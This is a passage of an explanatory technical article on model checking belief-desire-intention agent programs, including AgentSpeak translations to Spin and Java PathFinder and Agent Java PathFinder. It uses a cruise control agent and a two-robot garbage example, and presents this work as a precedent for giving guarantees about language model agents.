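# Verification of BDI agent programs as a precedent for language model agents

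## What is a BDI agent program, and what does it mean to model check one?

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) program chooses its actions by consulting three explicit records: the facts it currently holds about the world (its beliefs), the outcomes it is meant to bring about (its desires, or goals), and the courses of action it has already committed to (its intentions). Engineers have built such programs since the 1980s for air-traffic management, fault diagnosis on the space shuttle, telecommunications networks and simulated air combat. Because a BDI program's decision rules are written out in its code, a separate program called a model checker can go through every situation the BDI program could reach and test whether a requirement holds in all of them.

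Beginning in the early 2000s, researchers at the University of Liverpool and elsewhere built model checkers for BDI programs. Their results may be a precedent for the newer problem of giving guarantees about agents whose decisions come from a large language model. Judging that precedent requires knowing what BDI programs look like and what checking them involves.

### Where the idea comes from

The BDI scheme began as a theory of human action. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman rejects the view, held by several philosophers in the 1970s, that intending something is just having a suitable desire and suitable beliefs. He argues that people are "planning creatures" who often settle well in advance what they are going to do. Bratman (1987) developed this into a planning theory of intention, in which intentions are elements of partial plans and are used in later reasoning. For example, someone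 who has decided to take the train to a conference no longer considers driving and only has to work out which train to take.

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) sketches an architecture for an agent with limited time and computing power, in which plans play a major role in limiting how much further reasoning the agent has to do.

*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) makes the engineering argument for this design. Its main example is OASIS, an air-traffic management system then on trial at Sydney airport. OASIS ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, one for each arriving aircraft and a few global ones for jobs such as sequencing and modelling the wind. No single sensor reading gives such a system the whole situation, so it needs a component that stores and updates what it has sensed, which is its beliefs. It also has many objectives that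 cannot all be achieved together, so it needs a record of them, which is its desires. The wind may change while the system is still computing or halfway through a manoeuvre, and the two standard approaches both fail in that case. Classical decision theory would have the system recompute its choice after every change, which takes too long, and an ordinary program runs to the end whatever happens.

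Rao and Georgeff's compromise was to store the current choice, called the intention, and reconsider it only when something significant happens. In OASIS, the sequencing agent keeps to a landing order, even if the wind shifts, until it believes either that every aircraft has landed in that order or that the next one can no longer meet its arrival time.

The logic that Rao and Georgeff developed for such agents was too complex to run. Its proof procedures were not computable, so an agent that stops to prove theorems may stop for an unbounded time. Their working systems, the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) and its successor dMARS, therefore stored beliefs as a set of simple facts about the present, without "or" or "if", and know-how as a library of ready-made plans. Rao and Georgeff made these simplifications for speed, but the changes later made agents easier to verify too, because a tool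 can enumerate a set of facts and a fixed list of plans but not everything that follows in an open-ended logic.

Three languages matter for what follows. Rao published AgentSpeak(L) in 1996 as an abstract, logic-based distillation of PRS, to connect the running systems to the theory. Jason is an interpreter, written in Java, for an extended version of AgentSpeak, and is largely why people still program in the language. Dennis and Farwer presented Gwendolen in their 2008 paper *Gwendolen* as a test language for the Agent Infrastructure Layer, a Java toolkit for building BDI interpreters that a model checker can inspect. They warned that they did not intend it for actual programming. It became a working language anyway, and Dennis, Fisher and colleagues wrote satellite and car controllers in a variant of it in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2018).

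### The parts of a program

A BDI program starts with a belief base, a set of facts such as `safe`, often with a few rules for deriving further facts. Here, an agent "believes" a fact if it is in the belief base or follows from it by the rules. The programmer also gives the agent one or more initial goals. In Gwendolen, an achievement goal lasts until the agent acquires the matching belief, so the goal `at_speed_limit` disappears once the agent believes it is at the speed limit.

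The rest of the program is the plan library. Each plan has the form

`trigger : guard ← body`

A plan's trigger is an event in which the agent gains a belief, loses one, or adopts a goal. The guard is a condition on the agent's beliefs, and sometimes on its goals, that must hold before the agent may use the plan. The body lists the steps, which can be actions in the world, changes to the belief base, or new goals that need plans of their own. Once the agent has picked a plan, the remaining steps and the event that prompted them make up an intention. An agent may have several intentions in progress at once.

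Guards can test for the absence of a belief, which is easy to mistake for a belief that something is false. In Gwendolen, "does not believe that the driver is braking" is true whenever the fact `driver_brakes` is missing from the belief base, even if the agent has no evidence that the driver's foot is off the pedal. The guard can therefore be true because the driver is not braking or because the brake sensor is dead.

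Writing behaviour as separate plans makes it easier to change. Rao and Georgeff report that when plans replaced Fortran rules in an air-combat simulator, the time needed to change a tactic fell from two months to less than a day, and that programmers can add plans without modifying existing ones. This helps verification less, because a new plan may well change how the existing ones run, and a proof about the earlier plan library does not cover the enlarged one.

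### The reasoning cycle

An interpreter runs the program by repeating one cycle. The details differ between languages, but the outline is common to them:

1. **Perceive.** The interpreter collects the percepts, the pieces of information that currently reach the agent from its sensors or surroundings.
2. **Update beliefs.** It adds facts that are newly perceived and deletes those that are perceived no longer. Each change is an event.
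3. **Match triggers.** For an event that still needs a response, it finds every plan in the library whose trigger fits.
4. **Test guards.** Of those plans it keeps the ones whose guard follows from the belief base.
5. **Select.** If several plans remain, a selection function picks one. In Gwendolen the default is simply the first in the list, though an application can substitute its own function.
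6. **Execute.** The interpreter carries out one step of one intention and begins again.

Steps 3 to 5 are the deliberation, where the agent decides what to do. Every program in the language runs on the same interpreter, so a satellite controller and a car controller differ only in what their programmers wrote. The cycle does not create new plans. If no plan fits a goal, a Gwendolen interpreter raises another event to mark the problem, and the agent can respond only if the programmer has also written a plan for that event.

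### A cruise control agent

The smallest complete example in Dennis and colleagues is an adaptive cruise control for a car in a single motorway lane. The agent starts with an empty belief base and one goal, to be at the speed limit. It can receive four percepts: `safe`, `at_speed_limit`, `driver_accelerates` and `driver_brakes`. Software outside the agent uses the positions and speeds of both cars to work out whether the distance to the car in front is safe, and the agent receives only the result.

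One rule derives a fifth fact. The agent believes that it can accelerate if it believes `safe` and believes neither `driver_accelerates` nor `driver_brakes`. The seven plans, with labels added for convenience, are these:

| Label | Trigger | Guard | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | The agent adopts the goal of being at the limit | It believes it can accelerate | Accelerate, then wait |
| Hold back | The agent adopts the goal of being at the limit | It does not believe it can accelerate | Suspend until it believes it can |
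| Cruise | It comes to believe it is at the limit | It believes it is at the limit and can accelerate | Maintain speed |
| Resume | It stops believing it is at the limit | It does not believe it is at the limit and does not already have the goal | Adopt the goal again |
| Brake | It stops believing it is safe | It believes neither that it is safe nor that the driver is braking | Brake |
| Follow accelerator | It comes to believe the driver is accelerating | It believes this, believes it is safe, and does not believe the driver is braking | Accelerate |
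| Follow brake | It comes to believe the driver is braking | It believes the driver is braking | Brake |

In the language, Speed up is a single line: `+!at_speed_limit [achieve] : {B can_accelerate} ← perf(accelerate), wait`. Here `+!` marks the adoption of a goal, `B` stands for "believes", and `perf` passes a command to the car's control system. The driver's actions take precedence over the agent's, except that the agent does not accelerate if the driver presses the accelerator when the agent does not believe it is safe.

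Two cycles show how it works. Suppose the car is below the speed limit, the road ahead is clear, and the agent has just started.

In the first cycle, the interpreter receives the percept `safe` and adds it to the belief base. Adopting the initial goal was an event, and it matches the triggers of two plans, Speed up and Hold back, so the interpreter checks their guards. By the rule, the agent believes that it can accelerate, because `safe` is present and the two facts about the driver are absent. The guard of Speed up therefore holds, and the guard of Hold back, which is its negation, fails. The interpreter turns the body of Speed up into an intention and executes the first step, which makes the car accelerate. The step "wait" has not yet been executed.

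Then the car in front slows down and the gap closes. In the second cycle `safe` is no longer among the percepts, so the interpreter deletes that belief. The deletion triggers one plan, Brake, whose guard holds because the agent believes neither that it is safe nor that the driver is braking, and the car brakes. The intention from the first cycle is still waiting. When the wait ends, the agent has not achieved its goal, so the interpreter looks for a plan again. The rule no longer gives the agent permission to accelerate, so the interpreter selects Hold back, and the intention is suspended until the road is safe.

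The trace follows the general outline, but Gwendolen's own cycle has more steps. Dennis and Farwer divide it into six stages and put perception near the end, after execution. A percept creates an intention to change the belief base instead of changing it directly, so that a programmer can write plans that account for how reliable the information is. The second cycle above therefore takes three passes in Gwendolen. The interpreter detects that `safe` has gone in the first, deletes the belief in the second, and finds the plan and brakes in the third. Between the first two passes, the agent still believes it is safe. Whether anything bad can happen in that gap depends on which other intentions the interpreter might pick up first, and such questions are hard to answer by tracing examples.

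### States, runs and temporal logic

Model checking uses exhaustive search instead of tracing examples. A state is a complete snapshot of the system at one instant. The cruise control agent's state consists of its beliefs, its goals, its intentions with the steps remaining in each, the stage of the reasoning cycle, and the available percepts. A run is a sequence of states, each of which can follow the one before it. Runs branch wherever more than one thing can happen next, and a single agent's runs branch mainly because of the outside world. After the first cycle above, `safe` may or may not persist, the driver may or may not touch a pedal, and each possibility begins a different run.

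Requirements on runs need a language that can refer to time. The usual choice is linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators to ordinary logic. For a run *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, … and a statement φ:

- □φ, read "always φ", holds at *s*ᵢ if φ holds at *s*ⱼ for every *j* ≥ *i*.
- ◇φ, read "eventually φ", holds at *s*ᵢ if φ holds at *s*ⱼ for some *j* ≥ *i*.
- φ U ψ, read "φ until ψ", holds at *s*ᵢ if ψ holds at some *s*ⱼ with *j* ≥ *i* and φ holds at every state from *s*ᵢ up to the one before *s*ⱼ.

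"Until" is the basic operator. "Eventually φ" means "true until φ", and "always φ" means "not eventually not φ". A program satisfies a formula only if all its runs do, so one run that violates the formula is enough to show that the program does not satisfy it.

To talk about agents, Dennis and colleagues add operators for what an agent believes, wants, intends and does. One of their examples concerns a rescue robot: if the robot believes it has found a trapped human, then eventually it either believes that the human is free or intends to free the human. For the car, the central requirement is

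□(**A** accelerate → **B** safe)

or in words: whenever the agent accelerates, it believes that it is a safe distance from the car in front. Dennis and colleagues proved this automatically, for all combinations of the four percepts. The belief operator does important work in the formula. It refers to what is in the belief base, and the formula would hold just as well for a car with a faulty distance sensor.

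### Safety, liveness and counterexamples

The requirement on acceleration is a safety property, which says that something bad never happens. Here, the bad thing is accelerating without the belief that it is safe. If a program violates a safety property, the violation occurs at a definite point, and the run up to that point demonstrates it. Model checkers print that run, called a counterexample, which is often more useful to a programmer than a proof because it shows how to reproduce the fault.

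Dennis and Farwer give a small example in which an agent believes that a block is available and that its hands are empty. Its one plan for picking something up adds the belief that it has picked up the block, then deletes the belief that its hands are empty. For one step between these updates, the agent believes both that it has picked up the block and that its hands are empty, which a casual reader of the plan might not expect. The fault, if it is one, lies entirely in the order of the two updates.

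The code shows why the cruise control program passes its test. Only Speed up and Follow accelerator contain the action "accelerate", and the guard of each requires the belief `safe`. In each plan the action is the first step of the body, so the interpreter tests the guard and accelerates within the same pass. Suppose a programmer reverses the two steps of Speed up, so that the agent waits and then accelerates. The guard is unchanged and the plan still reads sensibly, but the interpreter does not test a guard again once it has selected the plan. A model checker would find a run in which `safe` arrives, the agent selects Speed up and begins to wait, `safe` disappears, the agent drops the belief and brakes, the wait ends, and the car accelerates towards the vehicle in front. The fault comes from the timing of two overlapping intentions rather than from any single plan, and people reading code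 or writing tests tend to overlook such overlaps.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the agent eventually believes it is at the speed limit, ◇**B** at_speed_limit. No finite stretch of a run can refute it, since the good thing might still happen later. A counterexample has to be an infinite run, and in a system with finitely many states it can be a path leading into a loop that the system can repeat forever. For the cruise control agent, one counterexample is a run in which the car in front always stays too close, so `safe` never arrives, Hold back stays suspended, and the agent never reaches the limit. The agent is behaving correctly in this run, so the property can't be proved without an assumption about the traffic.

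Some liveness failures come from the system that runs the agent. In another program by Dennis and Farwer, one agent asks a second agent to pick something up. They could not verify that the pick-up eventually happens, because the checker they used allowed runs in which the second agent never gets a turn on the processor. Excluding such runs requires assuming fairness, roughly that every agent able to act will eventually do so.

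### Why the number of states explodes

In its simplest form, a model checker starts from the initial state, generates every state that can come next, and does the same for each new state, recording the ones it has visited. If it runs out of new states without finding a violation, the property holds. This works only if the number of distinct states is finite and, in practice, small enough to search with the available memory and time.

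The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of percepts. Four percepts that may each be present or absent give 16 combinations, ten give 1,024, and twenty give more than a million. Over five successive rounds of perception, the cruise control agent could receive 16⁵ different sequences of input, which is also more than a million. The checker avoids going through all of them by recording the states it has visited. If two sequences leave the agent in the same state, the same things can happen afterwards, so the checker explores them only once.

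Intentions multiply the states further, because each snapshot of the agent includes its half-finished plans. If an interpreter may switch freely between two intentions of five steps each, it can interleave them in 252 ways. Running several agents together adds more states, because the state of the system combines the states of all its agents. Two agents with a thousand states each can have up to a million combined states. Researchers call this growth the state explosion problem. Much of the skill in model checking is leaving out detail that does not affect the property being checked, but there is always a risk of leaving out something that does.

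### Checking a model and checking the program

Traditionally, a model checker examines a model, which is a description, in the checker's own input language, of how one state of the system leads to another. Somebody has to write the description, or a translator that produces it, and the resulting theorem is about the description. For example, a modeller might represent each plan body in the faulty cruise control agent, the version with its steps reversed, as one indivisible step. This is a natural simplification that keeps the number of states down, but the modeller would then prove that the agent never accelerates without believing it is safe, which is true of the model but not of the car.

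Program model checking avoids the separate description by executing the program itself along all its possible paths. The best-known tool of this kind for Java is Java PathFinder, which originated at NASA. It is a modified Java virtual machine, the software that runs Java programs. When an execution can continue in several ways, it can save the state, follow one path, then go back and follow the next. Many interpreters for BDI languages are written in Java, so Java PathFinder can run the interpreter while the interpreter runs the agent's plans. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which Dennis and colleagues used to check the cruise control agent, adapts the tool for this purpose.

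Dennis and colleagues describe program model checking as typically much slower than standard model checking, because the tool has to execute real code, including the interpreter, to produce each new state. The program also doesn't include the road, other cars or sensors, so the person running the check must still supply a model of the outside world that determines which percepts can arrive and when. Any proof about the program therefore depends on that model, even though the check runs the real code.

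### The agent on the other side of the comparison

A language model agent also runs in a loop. It consists of a large language model, which is a neural network trained to continue text, and a surrounding scaffold of ordinary code. The scaffold assembles an input from the instructions, the record of what has happened so far and a description of the available tools. It sends this to the model, carries out any action or tool call in the text that comes back, adds the result to the record, and repeats until the task is finished or a limit is reached. Perception and execution have recognisable counterparts here, but one call to the model replaces matching triggers, testing guards and selecting a plan. A cruise controller built this way would put the goal, the latest readings and a list of permitted commands into the input, and the model might output "accelerate". The controller would have no library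 of seven plans to read, and no guard that checks `safe` unless the scaffold's programmer had added one.

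## How were AgentSpeak programs first model checked?

Rafael Bordini, Michael Fisher, Willem Visser and Michael Wooldridge first model checked AgentSpeak programs by translating them into a form that an existing model checker could read, rather than running them on an AgentSpeak interpreter. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2003) translated them into Promela, the input language of Spin, a model checker that Gerard Holzmann developed for concurrent systems such as communication protocols. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2004) translated them into Java, for Java PathFinder. *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking* (Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, 2006) describes both translations and compares them on one example.

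### Making the program finite

AgentSpeak as Rao defined it does not guarantee a finite number of states. If a plan responds to the belief `visited(1)` by adding `visited(2)`, and so on, the agent never returns to an earlier state and the search never ends. Bordini and colleagues therefore defined AgentSpeak(F), a finite version of the language. For the Promela translation, the programmer has to supply nine limits:

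| Limit on | What the programmer must know to set it |
|---|---|
| Arguments of a predicate or action | The program text |
| Conditions in one guard | The program text |
| Variables in one plan | The program text |
| Facts with the same predicate held at once | How many such facts can pile up in any run |
| Facts in the belief base at once | The largest belief base in any run, not just the initial one |
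| Pending events | How quickly the surroundings change |
| Plan instances in progress | How many plans run at once and how deeply they call one another |
| Actions waiting for the environment | How far the agents can get ahead of the environment |
| Messages waiting for one agent | How large a backlog can build up |

A translator could work out the three limits that depend only on the program text. The other six depend on what happens when the program runs, which isn't known before model checking, so the programmer has to guess them. If a guess is too low, an assertion in the generated code fails and verification stops, which prevents a false proof. The programmer then raises the limit and starts again.

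The limit on plan instances is the easiest to set too low. In the robot program described below, the plan for walking to a place moves the robot one step and then adopts the goal of walking there again. Each repetition adds a plan instance on top of the previous ones, so a longer walk needs a higher limit.

AgentSpeak(F) also excludes four features of the language:

- **Nested terms.** A fact such as `at(robot, square(3,4))` is not allowed. The programmer has to flatten it to `at(robot,3,4)`.
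- **Goals with unfilled variables.** In AgentSpeak, a plan can adopt the goal `!find_route(R)` and get the route back in `R`. In AgentSpeak(F) the called plan has to store the route as a belief, and the calling plan has to look it up afterwards.
- **Negated conditions with unfilled variables.** A guard can't contain `not(garbage(X))`, meaning that there is no garbage anywhere. It has to name the place. Rao's original definition had the same restriction, but practical interpreters had dropped it.
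- **One predicate name with different numbers of arguments.** The programmer has to rename one of them. This applies only to the Promela translation.

Programmers who use arithmetic in AgentSpeak(F) must themselves make sure that the numbers stay within a finite range. The language also has no way to handle a failed plan.

### An agent in a language without agents

Promela describes processes that run side by side and exchange messages through channels, which are queues with a fixed capacity. It has no beliefs, goals or plans, and it does not even have strings. The translator therefore gives every name in the agent program a number, and uses channels as lists:

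- `b` holds the belief base, with one message for each fact.
- `p` holds the current percepts in the same format. The environment writes to it and all the agents read it.
- `e` holds the events. Each message records whether the agent gained or lost something, whether that was a belief or a goal, which fact it concerned, and which plan instance caused it.
- `i_data` is an array with one row for each plan instance in progress. A row records the plan, the next step, the values of the variables, and the row of any plan that is waiting for this one to finish.
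- `i` holds the numbers of the rows that are ready to run.
- `a` holds the actions that the agents have requested.

A cut-down version of the cruise control agent shows how these fit together. AgentSpeak(F) has no rules for deriving facts and no "suspend until" step, so the guard spells out when the car can accelerate, and the arrival of `safe` prompts the agent to adopt its goal:

```
+safe : not(at_speed_limit) <- !at_speed_limit.
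+!at_speed_limit : safe & not(driver_accelerates)
                        & not(driver_brakes) <- accelerate.
```

Let `safe` be number 1 and `at_speed_limit` number 2. At the start, the environment has put 1 into `p`. Because 1 is not in `b`, the belief revision code copies it there and adds the event "gained belief 1" to `e`. The event selection code takes that event and tries the plans in program order. The first plan's trigger matches, and its guard holds because 2 is not in `b`, so the code fills row 0 of `i_data` with this plan and puts 0 into `i`.

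The intention selection code then takes 0 from `i` and executes the plan's only step, which adopts a goal. This adds the event "gained goal 2, caused by row 0" to `e`. The code does not put 0 back into `i`, so the first plan has to wait.

In the next cycle, the goal event matches the second plan. Its guard holds because 1 is in `b` and the numbers for the two driver facts are not. The code puts the plan in row 1 and records that row 0 is waiting for it. The plan's only step adds "accelerate" to `a`. The plan is then finished, so the code frees row 1 and puts 0 back into `i`.

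If the driver is braking when the generated code reaches the goal event, neither plan applies. The code removes each event from `e` even when no plan applies, so the goal is lost and row 0 waits forever. The full cruise control program avoids this with its Hold back plan.

Spin treats checking messages, revising beliefs, selecting an event and executing a step as four indivisible operations, and explores every order in which the agents' operations can interleave. The user has to write the environment as another process in Promela. The environment can remove 1 from `p` just after the agent has revised its beliefs, and the agent then accelerates based on an outdated belief.

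The Java translation is simpler. Plans become objects, the plan library becomes an ordinary collection, and the data structures can grow during a run, so most of the nine limits are unnecessary. The user still has to keep the structures from growing too large to search. Users also don't need to know Promela to write the environment.

### What "believes" and "intends" mean

Spin can check a property such as "whenever the agent accelerates, it believes it is safe" only if "believes" has a definition that Spin can test. Bordini and colleagues took their definition from Bordini and Moreira's 2004 paper. *Proving BDI properties of agent-oriented programming languages* defines belief, desire and intention by the data structures of a running AgentSpeak agent. Bordini and Moreira wanted to find out which of nine principles about these three attitudes AgentSpeak satisfies. Rao and Georgeff had based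 the principles on Bratman's work.

Let *bs* be the belief base, *I* the set of intentions and *E* the set of pending events. An intention is a stack of plans, and a pending event may carry an intention that is waiting for it. Then:

- The agent **believes** φ if φ ∈ *bs*.
- The agent **intends** φ if some plan with the trigger `+!φ` is in one of the stacks in *I*, or in a waiting stack attached to an event in *E*.
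- The agent **desires** φ if the event `+!φ` is in *E*, or if the agent intends φ.

After the first cycle above, the cruise control agent desires to be at the speed limit but does not intend it, because it has not yet chosen a plan for the goal. It intends to be at the limit once the second plan is in row 1, and stops intending this when the code frees the row. The car has only begun to speed up by then, and most people would say that the agent still intends to reach the limit.

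The belief definition also counts an agent as believing "not φ" whenever φ is not in its belief base, whereas Gwendolen's guards only test whether a belief is missing.

A fourth operator, "does", is true of an action when it is at the front of the queue `a`, about to be executed. This timing can affect whether the cruise control requirement holds, because the agent may request acceleration while it believes `safe` and then lose that belief while the request is still waiting in `a`. If the user's environment allows this, Spin will report a violation.

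Earlier work on model checking BDI logics defined belief, desire and intention differently. In the logics of Rao and Georgeff, an agent believes φ if φ is true in every world it considers possible, and further sets of worlds define its desires and intentions. A model checker for such a logic takes a description of all these worlds and tests whether a formula is true of it. Rao and Georgeff published algorithms for this in 1993, but Bordini and colleagues point out that they gave no method for obtaining the worlds from a program, and raise the same objection to a later approach by Benerecetti and Cimatti. Without such a method, no one can tell which program, if any, a checker's result applies to.

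Rao noted in his AgentSpeak paper that working BDI systems already tended to store beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures. With this representation, "robot 1 believes there is garbage here" becomes a test of whether a certain message is in a certain channel. A BDI property then becomes an ordinary linear temporal logic formula, which Spin can check without modification. The resulting language is less expressive because its operators apply only to single facts, so it cannot express what one agent believes about another agent's beliefs.

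### Two robots and some garbage

Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2003), in *Model Checking Multi-Agent Programs with CASP*, describe the toolkit that contains both translators and try it on a small auction with three agents. They checked, among other properties, that two of the bidders eventually both believe they have formed an alliance. Java PathFinder already scaled less well than Spin in these first tests. The 2006 comparison uses a different scenario, in which two robots clean a 5-by-5 grid.

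Robot r1 searches the grid square by square. When r1 finds a piece of garbage, it carries the piece to robot r2 in the middle of the grid, drops it, then returns to where it found the garbage and continues the search. Robot r2 burns any garbage that arrives on its square. The environment places two pieces of garbage at random. Picking up a piece can fail, but never more than twice in a row. The program for r1 has nine plans, and the program for r2 has one.

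Model checking found mistakes in early versions of the program. In one of them, a plan of r1 had an empty guard, so the robot responded to garbage it passed while already carrying another piece. Model checking also showed that one of the six properties was wrong. The property required that whenever r1 believes there is garbage on its square, there will eventually be garbage on r2's square. But if r1 has just delivered the last piece and r2 burns it before r1 updates its beliefs, r1 still believes there is garbage on its square, and there will never be garbage on r2's square again. The program behaves sensibly in this run, but the property did not allow for it.

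Both model checkers proved the other five properties. Bordini and colleagues give detailed figures for this one:

◇(**Int** r1 continue(check) ∧ **Bel** r1 checking(slots))

The formula means that r1 eventually intends to continue checking and at the same time believes that it is checking squares. The robot deletes the belief `checking(slots)` when it finds garbage, and the plan for `continue(check)` restores it only after the robot has walked back. Both conditions therefore hold only from that step until the plan ends. To prove the property, the model checker has to show that r1 completes a delivery and returns in every run.

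| | Spin | Java PathFinder |
|---|---|---|
| States | 333,413 | 236,946 |
| Memory | 210.51 MB | 366.68 MB |
| Time, garbage placed at random | 65.78 seconds | 18 hours 49 minutes |
| Time, garbage in two fixed squares | 5.25 seconds | 76.63 seconds |

With the garbage placed at random, Java PathFinder took about a thousand times as long as Spin, although it visited fewer states. It processed three or four states a second, compared with about five thousand for Spin. Much of the difference is the usual overhead of executing real code. With the garbage in fixed squares, Java PathFinder took only about fifteen times as long.

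Bordini and colleagues used an old version of Java PathFinder, and they expected at least a tenfold improvement from building some of the agent classes into the tool. They were also developing property-based slicing, which removes parts of a program that do not affect the property being checked. The scenario is tiny, with two robots, ten plans and 25 squares. Dennis and colleagues later used it to test their own model checker.

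### A new translator for every language

Spin's speed was a strong argument for the Promela translation, but Yang and Holvoet (2024), in *Model Checking of vGOAL*, object that the translation is difficult to understand and verifies an abstract version of the system instead of the real implementation. Programmers normally run AgentSpeak on an interpreter such as Jason, whereas Spin searches a second version of the reasoning cycle written in Promela. The Java translation has the same weakness, because it also generates new code from the agent program instead of checking Jason itself.

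The translators also could not be used for other languages. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, list ten languages for programming rational agents, and much of the Promela code described above is specific to AgentSpeak. Gwendolen, for instance, treats percepts and the end of a goal differently, so both the belief revision code and the handling of finished plans would be wrong for it. GOAL agents have beliefs, goals and rules for choosing actions, but no stacks of plans, so the definition of "intends" would not apply to them. MABLE, a C-like language with beliefs, desires and intentions, already had its own translator into Promela.

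In *A Flexible Framework for Verifying Agent Programs*, Dennis, Farwer and colleagues (2008) say that encoding beliefs and goals in the state of Spin or Java PathFinder is a complex task, at least part of which must be repeated for each language. Dennis and colleagues call the work "tedious and error-prone". An error in a translator can invalidate every proof made with it.

Dennis and colleagues rejected running an existing interpreter directly in Java PathFinder because the model checker would have no transparent access to the agent's beliefs and goals, and because the interpreter's many lines of irrelevant code, such as parsers, would make the search require too much computation. They proposed instead to build one set of Java classes for beliefs, goals, plans and intentions, connect it to the model checker once, and write the interpreter for each language on top of it.

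## How does Agent Java PathFinder check the agent code that runs?

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) runs an agent program on a specially written interpreter, which itself runs on a Java virtual machine that can go back and try a different path. AJPF tests the required property after each reasoning cycle. Together with the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), it makes up the Model Checking Agent Programming Languages (MCAPL) framework. The AIL contains shared Java classes that were meant to replace a separate translator for every language. When Dennis and colleagues published the first complete description in 2011, they had working interpreters for four languages. Adding another language required a new interpreter, but it could reuse the connection to the model checker.

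### From the agent program to the virtual machine

The agent program is the text the programmer wrote, such as the cruise control agent's seven plans. A parser turns it into AIL objects, including a belief base, a plan library and a set of intentions. These objects make up the agent's state while it runs, and the model checker reads them directly.

An AIL interpreter is a reasoning cycle divided into stages, each with one or more rules that specify changes to the agent's state. *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs* (Bordini, Dennis et al., 2008) gives a simple example of a rule that applies when the next step of an intention is to add a belief. The rule removes the step from the intention, puts the belief in the belief base and moves on to the next stage. The toolkit also has two ready-made rules for perception. One only updates the belief base, and the other also creates an intention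 for each change so that plans can respond to it. A language needs something like the second rule if losing the belief `safe` is meant to trigger a plan for braking.

Writing an interpreter mostly involves choosing and ordering rules, and adding new ones where the language differs. Dennis and colleagues needed about a week for SAAPL, a small abstract language, and about two weeks for GOAL. They represented GOAL's rules for choosing actions as plans without a trigger.

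The AIL stores each intention as a table, and the interpreter works through it from the top. Suppose the cruise control agent has the faulty version of Speed up, in which the programmer reversed the two steps. Once the agent has selected this plan, its intention is:

| Event | Step | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the goal of being at the limit | Wait | Believes it can accelerate |
| Adopted the goal of being at the limit | Accelerate | Always true |

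A fourth column holds the values of variables, but this plan has no variables. The plan's guard applies only to the first row, so the interpreter can carry out the second row regardless of what the agent believes by then.

AJPF runs the interpreter, an ordinary Java program, on Java PathFinder's virtual machine. That virtual machine is itself a Java program running on a normal virtual machine, and it backtracks to try the alternatives wherever an execution could continue in several ways. *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024) lists two sources of such choices: the order in which agents take their turns, and the percepts and messages that reach them. BDI languages generally make no random choices, so a single agent that always receives the same percepts has only one run, and model checking it would show no more than running it once.

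A controller object connects the interpreter to the property. It gets a list of agents from the multi-agent system and puts each one in its own thread, which alternates between running one reasoning cycle and checking the property. Dennis and colleagues had to write their own checker for temporal formulas because Java PathFinder no longer supported checking them after it became open source.

The controller communicates with the agents through two Java interfaces, one for a single agent and one for the whole system. It doesn't depend on how an agent reasons, so agents written in different languages can be checked together. In 2008, Dennis and Fisher verified a system that combined agents in Gwendolen, GOAL and SAAPL this way. Dennis and colleagues say AJPF could in principle also check platforms without an AIL interpreter, such as the Java framework JACK. They expected even small programs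 might take too long to check fully, because JACK lacks the AIL's measures for reducing the number of states.

### The property language

In the 2011 version, the simplest properties are five kinds of statement about a single fact or action *f* without variables. Four of them also name an agent, *ag*. A user can combine these into longer properties: if φ and ψ are properties, so are φ ∨ ψ, ¬φ, φ U ψ and φ R ψ. The five simple statements have the following meanings at a given state of the system:

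- B(*ag*, *f*), for "believes", holds if and only if *f* follows from the agent's state by the logical consequence relation of its programming language.
- G(*ag*, *f*), for "has the goal", holds if *f* is one of the agent's goals. AIL agents keep no separate list of goals, so the toolkit derives them from the events recorded in the intentions.
- A(*ag*, *f*), for "does", holds if the last action that changed the environment was *f* and *ag* performed it.
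- I(*ag*, *f*), for "intends", holds if *f* is one of the agent's goals and the agent has selected a plan that can achieve it.
- P(*f*), for "percept", holds if *f* is true in the environment, whether or not any agent has perceived it yet.

The operator U is "until", as before. R is "release", and φ R ψ means that ψ holds up to and including the first state in which φ holds, or forever if φ never does. "Always φ" is therefore "false R φ". Dennis and colleagues print the definition of R with φ and ψ swapped, but the output in the manual uses the usual order. The 2024 version adds an operator for an action the agent intends to take but has not yet taken.

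A proof about an agent's beliefs is informative about its decisions because the model checker evaluates B with the same logical consequence procedure that the AIL interpreter uses to evaluate plan guards. B(car, safe) is therefore true exactly when a guard that requires the belief `safe` would pass in the same state. B(car, can_accelerate) is likewise true when the rule for `can_accelerate` succeeds, even though that derived fact is never in the belief base. In the earlier Promela translation, "believes" meant that a certain message was in a certain channel, and someone had to make sure that this matched what the agent's guards tested.

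A language designer can replace the AIL's procedure, which also changes B. A bug in the procedure affects both the guards and the property. For example, if the procedure wrongly derived `safe`, the car would accelerate and AJPF would still report that the car believed it was safe.

The property language doesn't allow nested beliefs, such as "car 1 believes that car 2 believes it is safe". Agent programming languages typically do not implement a full logic of belief, so nothing in an agent's state would make such a statement true or false. Dennis and colleagues call their operators "shallow" and compare them to special predicates. A programmer could give car 1 a fact called `believes(car2, safe)`, and the operator B would test for it, but the fact would have no link to car 2's beliefs. Anyone who implements the interfaces for a new language can define a richer logic of belief.

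### One check by hand

In the syntax of the tool's property files, where D stands for A, the requirement on the cruise control agent is:

`[] (D(car, accelerate) -> B(car, safe))`

To check it on paper, suppose `safe` is the only percept and may be present or absent at the start of each cycle. The agent never learns that it is at the speed limit, and the driver never touches a pedal, so only the Speed up, Hold back and Brake plans can run. The agent believes it can accelerate whenever it believes `safe`.

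Suppose also that the interpreter has a simpler cycle than Gwendolen's. It reads the percept and updates the belief at once. If the agent has just lost the belief, the interpreter runs Brake and leaves everything else for the next cycle. Otherwise, it continues with the goal. A wait lasts until the next cycle, when the interpreter chooses a plan for the goal again. The agent then has five possible states:

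| State | Believes `safe` | Last action | Goal of being at the limit | Next state if `safe` is present | Next state if `safe` is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | None | No plan yet | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | Yes | Accelerate | Waiting, after Speed up | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | No | Brake | Waiting, after Speed up | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | No | Brake | Suspended by Hold back | 1 | 3 |
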